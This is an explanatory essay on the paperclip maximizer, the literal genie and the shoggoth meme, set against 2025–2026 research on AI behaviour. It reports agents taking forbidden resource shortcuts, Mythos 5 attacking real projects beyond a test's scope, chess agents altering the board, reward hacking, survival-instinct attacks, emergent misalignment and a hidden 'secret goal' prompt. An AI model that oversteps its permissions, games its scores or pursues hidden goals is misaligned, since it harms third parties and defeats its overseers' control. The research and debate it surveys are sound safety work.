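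In *Universal Paperclips*, a game the designer Frank Lantz released in October 2017, the player acts as the maximizer. As Rhizome describes it, the player starts by repeatedly clicking a button labelled "Make Paperclip" and uses the proceeds to buy automation, then a program that learns to beat the stock market and drones called HypnoDrones that advertise the product. By the end, the universe has become a paperclip factory. Yudkowsky called the game "lovely", although it tells the story he was trying to correct. It illustrates the orthogonality thesis fairly well, since intelligent people spend hours working out how to make more of something they have no use for.

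### Approving uses

Some people have come to like the idea of a paperclip-making world. Arun suspects it would be rich, because it would need mines, spacecraft and a great deal of science, and perhaps play and art to keep its machines inventive. He compares this with evolution, which selected only for reproduction and still produced music and friendship. He also doubts that the goal would last, because without a central authority to enforce it, machines that put fewer resources into paperclips and more into copying themselves would take over. Some might save material by making smaller paperclips. Yudkowsky's maximizer also makes its paperclips as small as possible, but only to make more of them, whereas Arun's machines would be gradually abandoning the goal.

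Arun grants that this would be a catastrophe for humanity. His argument depends on competition between machines that can change, which a maximizer that valued paperclips above everything would have good reason to prevent. He allows for a central controller but expects a few rogue machines to escape it, as cancer cells escape the body's defences.

Elena Burger's *Toward a Working Definition of Paperclip-Punk* (2025) uses the paperclip name for a style of web design and drops the thought experiment's forecast. The style features bright backgrounds, exploded diagrams, blueprint colours and graphs that respond to the cursor. Burger retells the thought experiment in its factory form, with an AI whose objective is to make as many paperclips as possible, and offers "a far more optimistic and subversive spin" on it. According to Burger, the style's ethos is that people can prod machines into self-awareness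 by making their interfaces responsive. The venture capital firm a16z republished the essay when she joined its writing staff.

By her criteria, Anthropic's interpretability research qualifies as paperclip-punk but the company's main website does not. Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Word, doesn't qualify either, because the style "repels anthropomorphization".

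## How the maximizer and the literal genie compare with present AI systems

The paperclip maximizer and the literal genie each suggest a way that AI systems go wrong. Neither was invented to describe a chatbot, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison with present systems.

A single-minded maximizer should push towards the same outcome on every attempt, and should take resources or avoid shutdown whenever that helps, whatever its instructions say. A system that gives up when the permitted route is closed, or that fails in a different way each time, would be evidence against this description. A literal genie should follow the wording of a request even when the speaker obviously meant something else. A system that fills in what the request left out is not a literal genie, nor is one that ignores the wording by breaking an explicit rule.

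### Consistent and erratic errors

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a superintelligence would be "supercoherent", pursuing one goal with complete consistency, as the factory version of the maximizer does. He argued that people are intelligent but still a "hot mess" of shifting and self-defeating aims, so a very capable AI might be one too.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors, and the work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

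$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers vary across repeated attempts. Suppose the right number of paperclips is 100. An AI that makes 120 every time has a squared error of 400, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. An AI that makes 80 half the time and 120 the other half also has an average squared error of 400, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. A maximizer with the wrong goal should have an error-incoherence near 0.

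Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, software bugs and questions about topics such as being disconnected. In every setting, the errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts above the median length were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

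Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved faster at identifying the target than at reaching it reliably. Averaging several answers reduces variance, and the average of 32 independent attempts has about 3 percent of the variance of one. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken and can't undo, such as deleting a file.

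Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example was an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. They added that a capable system might still consistently pursue a badly chosen goal that developers did train for, and they thought this made research on such goals relatively more important. This exception covers the factory version of the paperclip story, which Sohl-Dickstein had used to introduce the theory. If the results count against either version of the story, they count against the squiggle version.

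### What the critics answered

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the paper's measure of incoherence is a share of the error and ignores the error's size. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 is almost never wrong, yet nearly all its error counts as incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The measure can also hide an increase in consistent error, the kind that people fear. If one system has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9, and another has 0.1 of each, the first is more "incoherent" (90 percent against 50) but has ten times as much consistent error.

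RobertM also thought the evidence on size pointed the other way, since on four of five groups of questions the errors of Google's Gemma 3 models became more consistent as the models got larger. A co-author of the study agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a name for what the study measured. The co-author also apologised for a hastily written blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. In the comments on RobertM's post, the co-author argued that a model whose stray goals vary between attempts is less dangerous, because its bad behaviour is less likely to add up. The co-author also expected measured trends to predict superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

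They also disagreed about deception. RobertM complained that the study assumed away an AI that hides its aims, and the author replied that such an AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the AI acts on those aims, but while it is still behaving well, its only errors are unintentional, and researchers would learn nothing about its goal from thousands of attempts at exam questions. Hägele and colleagues acknowledged that their method needs a known right answer and so can't confidently measure hidden objectives.

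Other critics accepted the study's observations but disputed its conclusions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion. Even when attempts at the same question are compared, length may not have caused the errors, because an attempt may go wrong first and then run long. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* holds that "incoherence" covers at least three problems with different causes and fixes. The study is reasonable evidence about how models from the summer of 2025 failed at long tasks, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

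### Tests for instrumental goals

Other researchers have looked directly for behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks fall into six categories, including evading shutdown, self-replication and hiding unwanted behaviour.

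Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave these tasks to 16 versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in its post-training. The last stage was reinforcement learning that rewarded results a program can check, such as correct answers in mathematics. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each response showed the behaviour being tested.

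| Point in post-training | Tasks showing the behaviour, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell, whereas it should have kept rising if optimisation steadily turned language models into maximizers. The early rise is less certain than the later fall because a second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88 percent of the final model's responses but on only 55 percent at the peak, which is little better than tossing a coin. A larger model in the same family also went from 27 tasks at the start to 17 at the end.

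A positive score doesn't always suggest a maximizer. In one task, an AI is in charge of a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and the prompt requests its plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that lists hidden steps has answered the question, so it looks more like an obedient genie than a power-seeker. Alparslan and colleagues found that differences in prompt framing did not explain the overall trend, but the absolute rates are hard to interpret.

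Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) avoided this problem in *Instrumental Choices* by watching what agents did in working computer environments. Each of seven office-like tasks had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking cloud-computing credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Ten models tried each task three times under each of eight sets of conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

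That low average is weaker evidence against a maximizer than it looks, because the agents completed almost 99 percent of the tasks when the official route was open, so even a maximizer would have gained little from cheating. The runs in which the experimenters closed the official route are more informative. The agents took the forbidden shortcut in 37 of those 210 runs, or about 18 percent, compared with 4 of 210 when the route was open. A maximizer able to use the shortcut should have taken it nearly every time. In one task with the route closed, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Some agents may have failed to find a way around the block, so 18 percent could understate how often they were willing to cheat.

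When the rules permitted the shortcut, the agents took it in about 8 percent of runs if it helped with the task and in about half a percent if it didn't. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. A reminder would probably not restrain an agent that cared only about finishing. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found some support for the idea that instrumental incentives partly cause such behaviour, but no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

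Small changes in wording have had large effects elsewhere. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports a simulation in which GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83 percent of trials under the default prompt and 17 percent when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Some other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked under either prompt. A fixed drive to survive shouldn't depend so much on framing, though the samples were tiny, apparently six trials each.

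### Passing the test without doing the job

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, if a programming task comes with 20 automatic tests, a program that stores the 20 expected answers will pass them all and be useless for anything else. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities. This doesn't mean that the models cheated on every attempt.

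*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents playing a strong chess program occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. A literal genie told to win at chess would have to play by the rules, since moving the pieces illegally isn't winning even on the strictest reading of the words. The agents' behaviour is literal only in relation to the score, if "score" means whatever a grading program would record as a win. Unlike Midas's mistake, which was in his request, this one is in the reward, so even a user who words the request perfectly is exposed to it.

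The best present-day support for the factory version of the maximizer comes from a survey of the field, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which describes what happens when training optimizes too strongly for an imperfect measure of quality. The score keeps rising while the real quality of the work levels off and then gets worse, as Midas's welfare did once gold took up more than a third of his budget. The survey reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the measure on new human judgments slows the decline, but each round helps less. Unlike the maximizer, though, a model that cheats on a test with a top score of 100 gains nothing from making more and more test papers.

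### An attack and a separate answer

In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, AISI asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which in the worst case attacked a software project unconnected to the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. AISI (2026) said no real-world harm resulted.

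In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulation and questioned the model about it directly. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

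The finding bears on Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring. A system that merely misunderstood its task should also answer wrongly when asked about it, but Mythos 5 often answered correctly. This weakens the objection that a machine clever enough to understand people will therefore do what they mean.

The model may have had the knowledge without using it during the task, so it didn't necessarily go ahead knowing what it was doing. It frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. But errors that consistently favor continuing the task suggest more than poor reasoning. Anthropic investigated several other incidents and found a similar tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that Claude was on the real internet. It also found "recklessness", defined as willingness to take harmful actions "in the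 narrow pursuit of a task".

This kind of recklessness resembles that of Schneier and Raghavan's golem, which delivers what the user wanted and disregards the damage. A system can act this way during a single task simply by giving too little weight to everything outside the task. It needs no secret final goal, or any goal that lasts beyond the task.

### Present models and superintelligence

*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (Salib and Goldstein, 2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, argued that the classic case for AI catastrophe had become less convincing. As Salib and Goldstein describe it, that case treats an AI's goal as something like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. They argued that language models instead learn by imitating human text, so the models' goals should roughly resemble human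 ones, an idea related to what Anthropic researchers later called the persona selection model. They added that models have become excellent at reasoning without becoming maximizers, and found it hard to imagine one "neurotically counting and recounting" a user's paperclips until it had consumed the world.

They went further and wrote that this seems to refute the concerns about instrumental convergence. The later experiments don't support so strong a claim, because some agents took resources they had no right to when no honest option was available. The good behaviour of language models doesn't refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis either, since the thesis is only about what is possible, but it does undermine the assumption that a goal produced by training is like one drawn at random.

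Salib and Goldstein still saw two serious risks. First, reasoning models go through a further stage of training that rewards correct answers, however the model reaches them, and this might pull them away from humanlike goals. The results from OLMo-3 are mildly reassuring on this point, but those from Mythos 5 are not. Second, even humanlike AI systems might fight with people over scarce resources, as people do with each other. They therefore proposed giving sufficiently capable AI systems basic legal rights, such as the right to hold property and make contracts, so that both sides would have more to gain from cooperation.

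The usual reply is that the paperclip maximizer was about superintelligence, so the habits of present models are irrelevant. A commenter on RobertM's post replied this way to the hot mess study, and the reply applies equally to Salib and Goldstein. The commenter wrote that, in the original argument, coherence is closely tied to the ability to plan and adapt, regardless of how any existing system works. A data centre full of geniuses would have to pursue long projects coherently to get anything useful done.

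The reply is historically correct, since both Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about superintelligence in 2003. But people who set aside reassuring results because present models are the wrong kind of system can't then treat the attack by Mythos 5 as confirmation. The commenter's argument also doesn't fully support the image of a maximizer. Another participant in the same discussion observed that people get better at each of their projects without the projects serving a single overall aim. A builder can work steadily on one client's house for a year, then on a quite different one for another client. Companies that train agents for long projects are selecting for consistency within each project. A maximizer would have the same goal across all its projects, and none of these experiments measured that.

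## The shoggoth with a smiley mask: origin and later meanings

The shoggoth with a smiley mask began as a picture of a language model, whereas the paperclip maximizer and the genie are older than language models. On 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Twitter user called @lovetheusers wrote that people couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and had modified it "to be understandable". Another user, @TetraspaceWest, replied with a rough black-and-white drawing of two tentacled creatures. The one on the left is labeled "GPT-3". The one on the right, labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF", is nearly its mirror image but holds up a small smiley-face mask on one tentacle.

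The mask hides almost none of the creature, and the body behind it is unchanged. Tetraspace seems to have meant that RLHF gave the model a friendly appearance and left the rest of it much as it was. The drawing doesn't indicate what, if anything, the creature wants.

According to *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (Goujon and Ricci, 2024), a scholarly history of the image, the truth that people supposedly couldn't accept was that "GPT-3 is a mirror" of the humanity in its training text. If so, Tetraspace's reply immediately changed the claim, because a shoggoth is nothing like the people a mirror would show. Both comparisons could be apt, since a model might write like people and still work very differently inside.

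People had connected shoggoths with AI before Tetraspace did. In June 2015 someone posted a leaked picture on Reddit of a slimy creature that looked like several animals melted together. It was made with the technique behind Google's DeepDream software. A commenter asked whether the computer had created a shoggoth, referring to the picture and not the network that made it. Goujon and Ricci collected 1,271 posts from 2014 to 2024 that linked shoggoths with AI, and found that most of the comparisons before December 2022 were about looks.

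### Lovecraft's creature

Lovecraft wrote *At the Mountains of Madness* in 1931, and the magazine *Astounding Stories* published it in 1936. In the story, explorers in Antarctica find a dead city and learn its history from carvings on its walls. Its builders, aliens called the Old Ones, bred shoggoths as beasts of burden. In Project Gutenberg's text, a shoggoth is a shapeless mass of jelly, about fifteen feet across, that forms limbs, eyes and organs of speech as it needs them. The Old Ones controlled shoggoths by hypnotic suggestion, but the shoggoths eventually acquired a "dangerous degree of accidental intelligence" and a will that "echoed the will of the Old Ones without always obeying it".

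The shoggoths lost the war that followed. People who use the story as a warning about AI tend to leave out this defeat. The Old Ones tamed the survivors as cowboys tamed wild horses, and later bred more of them to build a city under the sea. The Old Ones abandoned their city on land because of a great cold, not a revolt, though the explorers find shoggoths still living in the ruins.

The 2022 drawing used the strangeness of Lovecraft's shoggoth but left out its servitude and revolt. The shape isn't quite Lovecraft's either. Goujon and Ricci trace the outline to Gl'bgolyb, a tentacled monster in the webcomic *Homestuck*.

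The drawing also left out the shoggoths' mimicry, which fits language models well. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* (2026), by the pseudonymous hedonicescalator, points out that the shoggoths' only voice was an imitation of their masters'. It also argues that their revolt had no motive and was closer to a malfunction than a rebellion. Lovecraft did write of their "stubborn volition", so they had some kind of will, but the carvings do not show what they wanted.

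### Janus's "Simulators"

Researchers were already discussing masks three months before the drawing. In September 2022 the pseudonymous researcher Janus argued in *Simulators*, published on LessWrong, that a base model fits none of the categories alignment researchers had inherited from Bostrom and others, such as agent, oracle and genie.

Janus's argument starts from how such a model is trained. Given the sentence "The answer is a question", it learns to predict "answer" after "The", then "is" after "The answer", and so on. To write something new, it predicts one word (or piece of a word), adds it to the text and predicts again. If the text describes a smuggler with a dangerous cargo, a good prediction will have the smuggler making plans. The smuggler has a goal, but the model would just as readily write about the customs officer or end the scene.

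Janus called the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra, and compared them to the laws of physics and the things those laws govern. The laws apply equally to people and rocks and have no goals of their own. On this view, a model that predicts text can produce characters with any goals without sharing those goals. It can also simulate characters less clever than itself. Janus quoted a Reddit user who got a correct answer from GPT-3 by telling it to simulate a "supersmart version of itself", which would be unnecessary if GPT-3 were an oracle that always gave its best answer.

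Janus also argued that a base model has no incentive to influence the world to make text easier to predict. During training it predicts text that already exists, so its own output has no consequences for it to learn from. This argument doesn't apply to RLHF, where people rate the model's own answers.

In the essay, Janus asks for a word for something that roleplays without the implication that "someone is behind the mask". The popular image arguably restores that implication, but in mid-January 2023 Janus posted a copy of it in which the masked creature explains that it exhibits the behaviours its creators engineered into it. Goujon and Ricci read this as blaming OpenAI for ChatGPT's faults.

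### A diagram of training

On 5 February 2023 another Twitter user, @anthrupad, posted a more elaborate drawing. The bulk of the monster is labelled "unsupervised learning", the stage that produces the base model. A pinkish human face growing out of it is labelled "supervised fine-tuning", in which the model learns from a smaller set of example answers. The smiley is labelled RLHF, with the note "cherry on top". The note alludes to a 2016 analogy in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun used a cake to compare how much information each kind of learning provides. Most of the cake stood for unsupervised learning and the cherry for reinforcement learning.

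The labels made the image useful for teaching. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used it to explain the stages of training in a thread that had nearly 700,000 views. But the diagram misleadingly gives each stage its own body part. In a real model, the later stages usually adjust the same weights that the first one set, so there is no separate mask to remove. The relative sizes of the monster and the smiley are also not evidence of how much RLHF changes a model.

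The image had meanwhile reached a much larger audience. Elon Musk posted a version on 22 February that got 72,000 likes before he deleted it, according to Know Your Meme, a site that catalogues internet jokes. Tetraspace's original had received 621 in a little over two months. Many people therefore probably saw the image without seeing the exchange about understanding GPT-3 that had prompted it.

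### What Tetraspace said it meant

Kevin Roose asked Tetraspace about the image for a *New York Times* article published on 30 May 2023. O'Toole (2024) quotes the reply in *Meme in AI*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Tetraspace said the shoggoth "represents something that thinks in a way that humans don't understand" and that is totally different from human thinking. The comparison, Tetraspace said, didn't necessarily imply that a language model was evil or sentient, only that its true nature might be unknowable.

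This account came only five months after the December post and fits its subject, which was whether people could understand GPT-3. It offers little reassurance, though, because Tetraspace also described the creature as an "incomprehensible-eldritch-horror", and if nobody can know a system's nature, nobody can rule out that it is hostile.

In the same message, O'Toole already goes further than the interpretation he quotes. He reads the creatures as indifferent to human needs and the mask as letting them "pretend to care". Both are claims about what the model is really like, which Tetraspace thought people might be unable to know.

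### Five later uses

People have since used the creature and the mask for several different pairs of things.

| Use | The creature | The mask |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowable system | Any language model | Whatever makes it seem familiar |
| Hostile agent | Something with aims of its own | Good behaviour that it puts on |
| Base model and persona | A predictor that can play many characters | The assistant, one of those characters |
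| Working and answer | The reasoning a model writes first | The answer it then presents |
| Markets and bureaucracies | A vast system that condenses human knowledge | Its friendly public side |

The first use has changed least. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a lecture for a course on post-training, Lambert says the meme is now less about RLHF and more about how little people understand these models. The lecture includes a photograph of shoggoth stickers from a December 2025 party. In 2026 a member of the team that runs LessWrong, commenting on *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, wrote that colleagues say "I asked shoggoth" where other people would say "I asked Claude". They do this to remind themselves that they are working with alien entities they don't fundamentally understand or trust. The mask is gone, but the meaning is still close to Tetraspace's claim.

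The hostile reading was in print by July 2023. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) took the meme's implied lesson to be that language models may be untrustworthy servants that "will devour us if they get half a chance". Farrell rejected that lesson, so his description is better evidence of how a critic understood the image than of what its users believed. But some people who used the meme did talk as if a real self was hidden inside the model. After a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Roose that it wanted to be "free" and "alive", a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth".

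The failure that the image illustrates has shifted. In Tetraspace's version people fail to understand a system, while in the hostile version the system deceives them. Readers who know Lovecraft can easily supply the shoggoths' revolt, which the drawing left out, much as Gentner's account of analogy would predict. The two versions also need different evidence. If researchers cannot explain how a model produces its answers, that supports the first version but is not evidence of deception. Know Your Meme gives a third version, in which companies use the mask to hide the "true powers" of AI tools so that they can sell the tools to the public.

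Scott Alexander linked the image to Janus's theory in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, on 26 January 2023, and Tetraspace coloured in the drawing for the occasion. Alexander had previously thought that RLHF turned a simulator into something like an oracle or a genie, but he now thought that GPT could only simulate. If trainers punish it for playing bad characters, it plays good ones, until it plays only one, called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. On this view, ChatGPT is playing a part when it describes itself as a machine learning model, just as it is when it claims to be Darth Vader, although the first description happens to be true.

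This also moves the danger from the creature to the mask. One answer Alexander considered was that a pure simulator is harmless but the character it plays might not be. An assistant devoted to helping people could take over the world to help them more effectively, including those who didn't want help. In the hostile reading, the danger is the creature, and people wish the assistant's good behaviour were real.

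The shoggoth was meant to show that GPT is very unlike a person, but Alexander then reversed that point as well. He suggested that babies also start out as predictors, and that their parents' rewards and punishments train them to play a pleasing character, which in his own case he called "Scott".

The fourth use applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In November 2024, the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Abram Demski proposed on LessWrong that developers split such a system into a "Shoggoth" that does the reasoning and a "Face" that reads it and writes the answer. Developers would train only the Face to make a good impression, so that training would put less pressure on the Shoggoth to tidy up its reasoning for human readers. In this use, the creature and the mask are two parts of a working system rather than two stages of its training. The moral is also almost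 reversed, because the shoggoth is now the part that people hope to be able to read.

### Markets and bureaucracies

In June 2023 Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi applied the image to institutions in an essay for *The Economist*, *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023). They argued that language models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. Farrell's longer version uses prices to explain the resemblance. A firm that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how anyone mines lithium, only what lithium costs, and the price sums up more knowledge than any one person could hold. Bureaucratic categories and opinion polls also condense what millions of people know or want, and lose a great deal of it. A language model does the same with written text, though Farrell considers the older systems far greater and calls the model "a baby waving its pseudopods"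 at them.

Here the shoggoth metaphor is applied to something new, as the paperclip maximizer was when people used it to describe companies. But Farrell isn't describing the pursuit of a single aim, since he denies that markets, bureaucracies or language models can make choices of their own. He and Shalizi also reverse the moral, because what lies behind the mask is human. This returns to the image of a mirror in the post that Tetraspace was answering.

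Their comparison of machine-learning systems to markets and bureaucracies is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a system is hostile because it is strange. People have lived for two centuries with systems that nobody fully understands, and sometimes suffered badly from them, but those systems had no hidden intentions. The comparison is a less convincing reason to stop worrying about a revolt. Farrell concludes that machine-learning systems will not rise up "any more (or any less)" than markets and bureaucracies already have. But Shalizi notes in his own summary, *On Shoggothim* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2023), that the older systems "actually run on human beings". Clerks can refuse an order and customers can stop buying, whereas an AI agent that runs on computers doesn't need anyone's cooperation at each step.

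The institutional use has lasted. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems. *Responding To The Algorithmic-Climate-Security-Weird Era*, from the Centre for Strategic Futures, a Singapore government think tank, adds the changing climate to the list of shoggoths. The climate is vast and hard to predict, but it doesn't condense anyone's knowledge and has no friendly face, so this use keeps little of either Farrell and Shalizi's claim or Tetraspace's.

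## Whether anything stands behind the mask

The 2022 drawing leaves open what the creature is. *Hopeful hypothesis the persona jukebox*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the image as "very vague about what is behind the mask". People who use it often make four claims together, though any one could be true without the others: the system beneath the persona is alien, it is a single agent, it has goals of its own, and post-training changes only its surface.

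| Claim | How it could be true alone |
|---|---|
| The system is alien | It predicts text by methods no person uses and wants nothing, and post-training reworks it throughout |
| It is a single agent | Post-training creates one humanlike actor who plays every part and wants only what the part requires |
| It has goals of its own | Post-training leaves several humanlike habits, such as prolonging conversations, with no agent in charge of them |
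| Post-training changes only the surface | The base model is a store of humanlike characters, and post-training picks one |

### Masks all the way down

The March 2023 LessWrong post *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?* questions the idea of a single agent behind the mask. It compares the search for a model's true identity to a shell game in which the swindler removes the ball before the player bets. A model can play a shoggoth, but according to the post, there is no reason to think this role is any more real than the friendly assistant. The post proposes that the model is "a giant pile of masks", none of which is the true one.

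According to the post, a system could have superhuman abilities without a superhuman mind underneath, because it could combine the knowledge of different masks. Suppose a scientist would answer a multiple-choice question with A or B, a doctor with A or C, and a poet with A or D, and each is equally likely to give either answer. Averaging their probabilities gives one half for A and one sixth for each other answer, although none of the three could have settled on A on their own.

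Ronny Fernandez replied that the shoggoth was never supposed to be one of the characters. It is the process that turns a sequence of words into probabilities for the next one, and people who want to see it should look at those probabilities instead of the conversation. He imagined an agent that loves making little balls obey the laws of physics. People could arrange the balls to simulate a creature that wants to conquer the world of balls, or one that wants a pint of chocolate ice cream. The agent's own goal would be the same in both cases and unrelated to what the creature wants.

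Other commenters thought the two pictures barely conflicted. One said that a creature made of masks, each active in its own context, could fairly be called a "deeply alien mind". Another said Lovecraft's monster worked as a metaphor because it lacks human-like motivations. The post's author accepted that a shoggoth could be a pile of masks, but worried that most people who hear the word imagine "a single cohesive mind". The worry was reasonable, since Yudkowsky had tweeted about what motivation the "actual shoggoth" has.

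Part of the disagreement was about the word "goal". In a behavioural sense, a model has the goal of predicting text if that is what it reliably does. In a mechanistic sense, it must also represent an outcome internally and choose its actions by comparing that outcome with what it perceives. A river has the goal of reaching the sea only in the behavioural sense, while a ship's navigator can have it in both. Saying that the shoggoth has the behavioural goal of predicting text reveals little about safety, because the same model could predict the words of an honest person or a swindler.

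One commenter argued that goals in the second sense would eventually appear. He thought a simulator must be at least as clever as the cleverest character it can model, so a sufficiently powerful one would become an intelligence that could control its characters. The author replied that physics produces intelligent people without being intelligent. The commenter answered that physics does not have to work within limited resources, whereas a model has to reason efficiently about which details matter. This is a good reason to expect sophisticated reasoning behind the characters, but a system could reason that way and still have no goal beyond predicting the next word correctly.

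### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, developed the idea that users mostly deal with a character. The three Anthropic researchers argue that pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, teaches it to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. They acknowledge that Janus and others had similar ideas earlier. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, says more bluntly that "you're talking not to the AI itself but to a character".

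On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. Rewarding a model for falsely denying that it has confidential instructions may therefore make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. The theory also allows for learning something new. For instance, no character in the earlier text knew Anthropic's format for operating software tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it.

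One of the three kinds of evidence that Marks and colleagues survey is behavioural. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another case, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including a line about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed the line with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, and think the model borrowed it from stories about AI. The paperclip maximizer was invented to explain a danger, but it is now also a character that models can imitate.

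The evidence from generalization comes from how models behave after narrow training. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Another learned from written descriptions that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German without having been trained on examples of German answers. The third kind of evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity. Researchers often find that the internal patterns that represent a trait such as sarcasm in characters from the training text also affect how the Assistant behaves.

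Some behaviour fits the theory less well. Models that are good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8 immediately after working out that it was true. Marks and colleagues compare such mistakes to a fictional chemist getting the boiling point of water wrong because the novelist doesn't know it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because humanlike behaviour supports it and strange behaviour can be explained as the model playing its character badly.

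They leave open whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. The masked shoggoth, at one extreme, plays the Assistant for reasons of its own and might stop. At the other extreme, an "operating system" runs the Assistant and has no more aims than the laws of physics do. A "router", a simple mechanism for choosing characters, falls between the two. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, it might learn to change character whenever a user seemed to lose interest. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

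There could also be a humanlike actor behind the Assistant, with motives people would recognise. Or the model might be writing a story in which a helpful assistant is gradually corrupted without having planned it. Marks and colleagues are unsure which of these views is right.

### Two experiments on characters inside models

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model develops after training on a narrow bad task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained models on code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational.

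At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 bad answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then tested every model on the same 44 prompts, which ranged from health questions to requests for political opinions. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct answers stayed well behaved.

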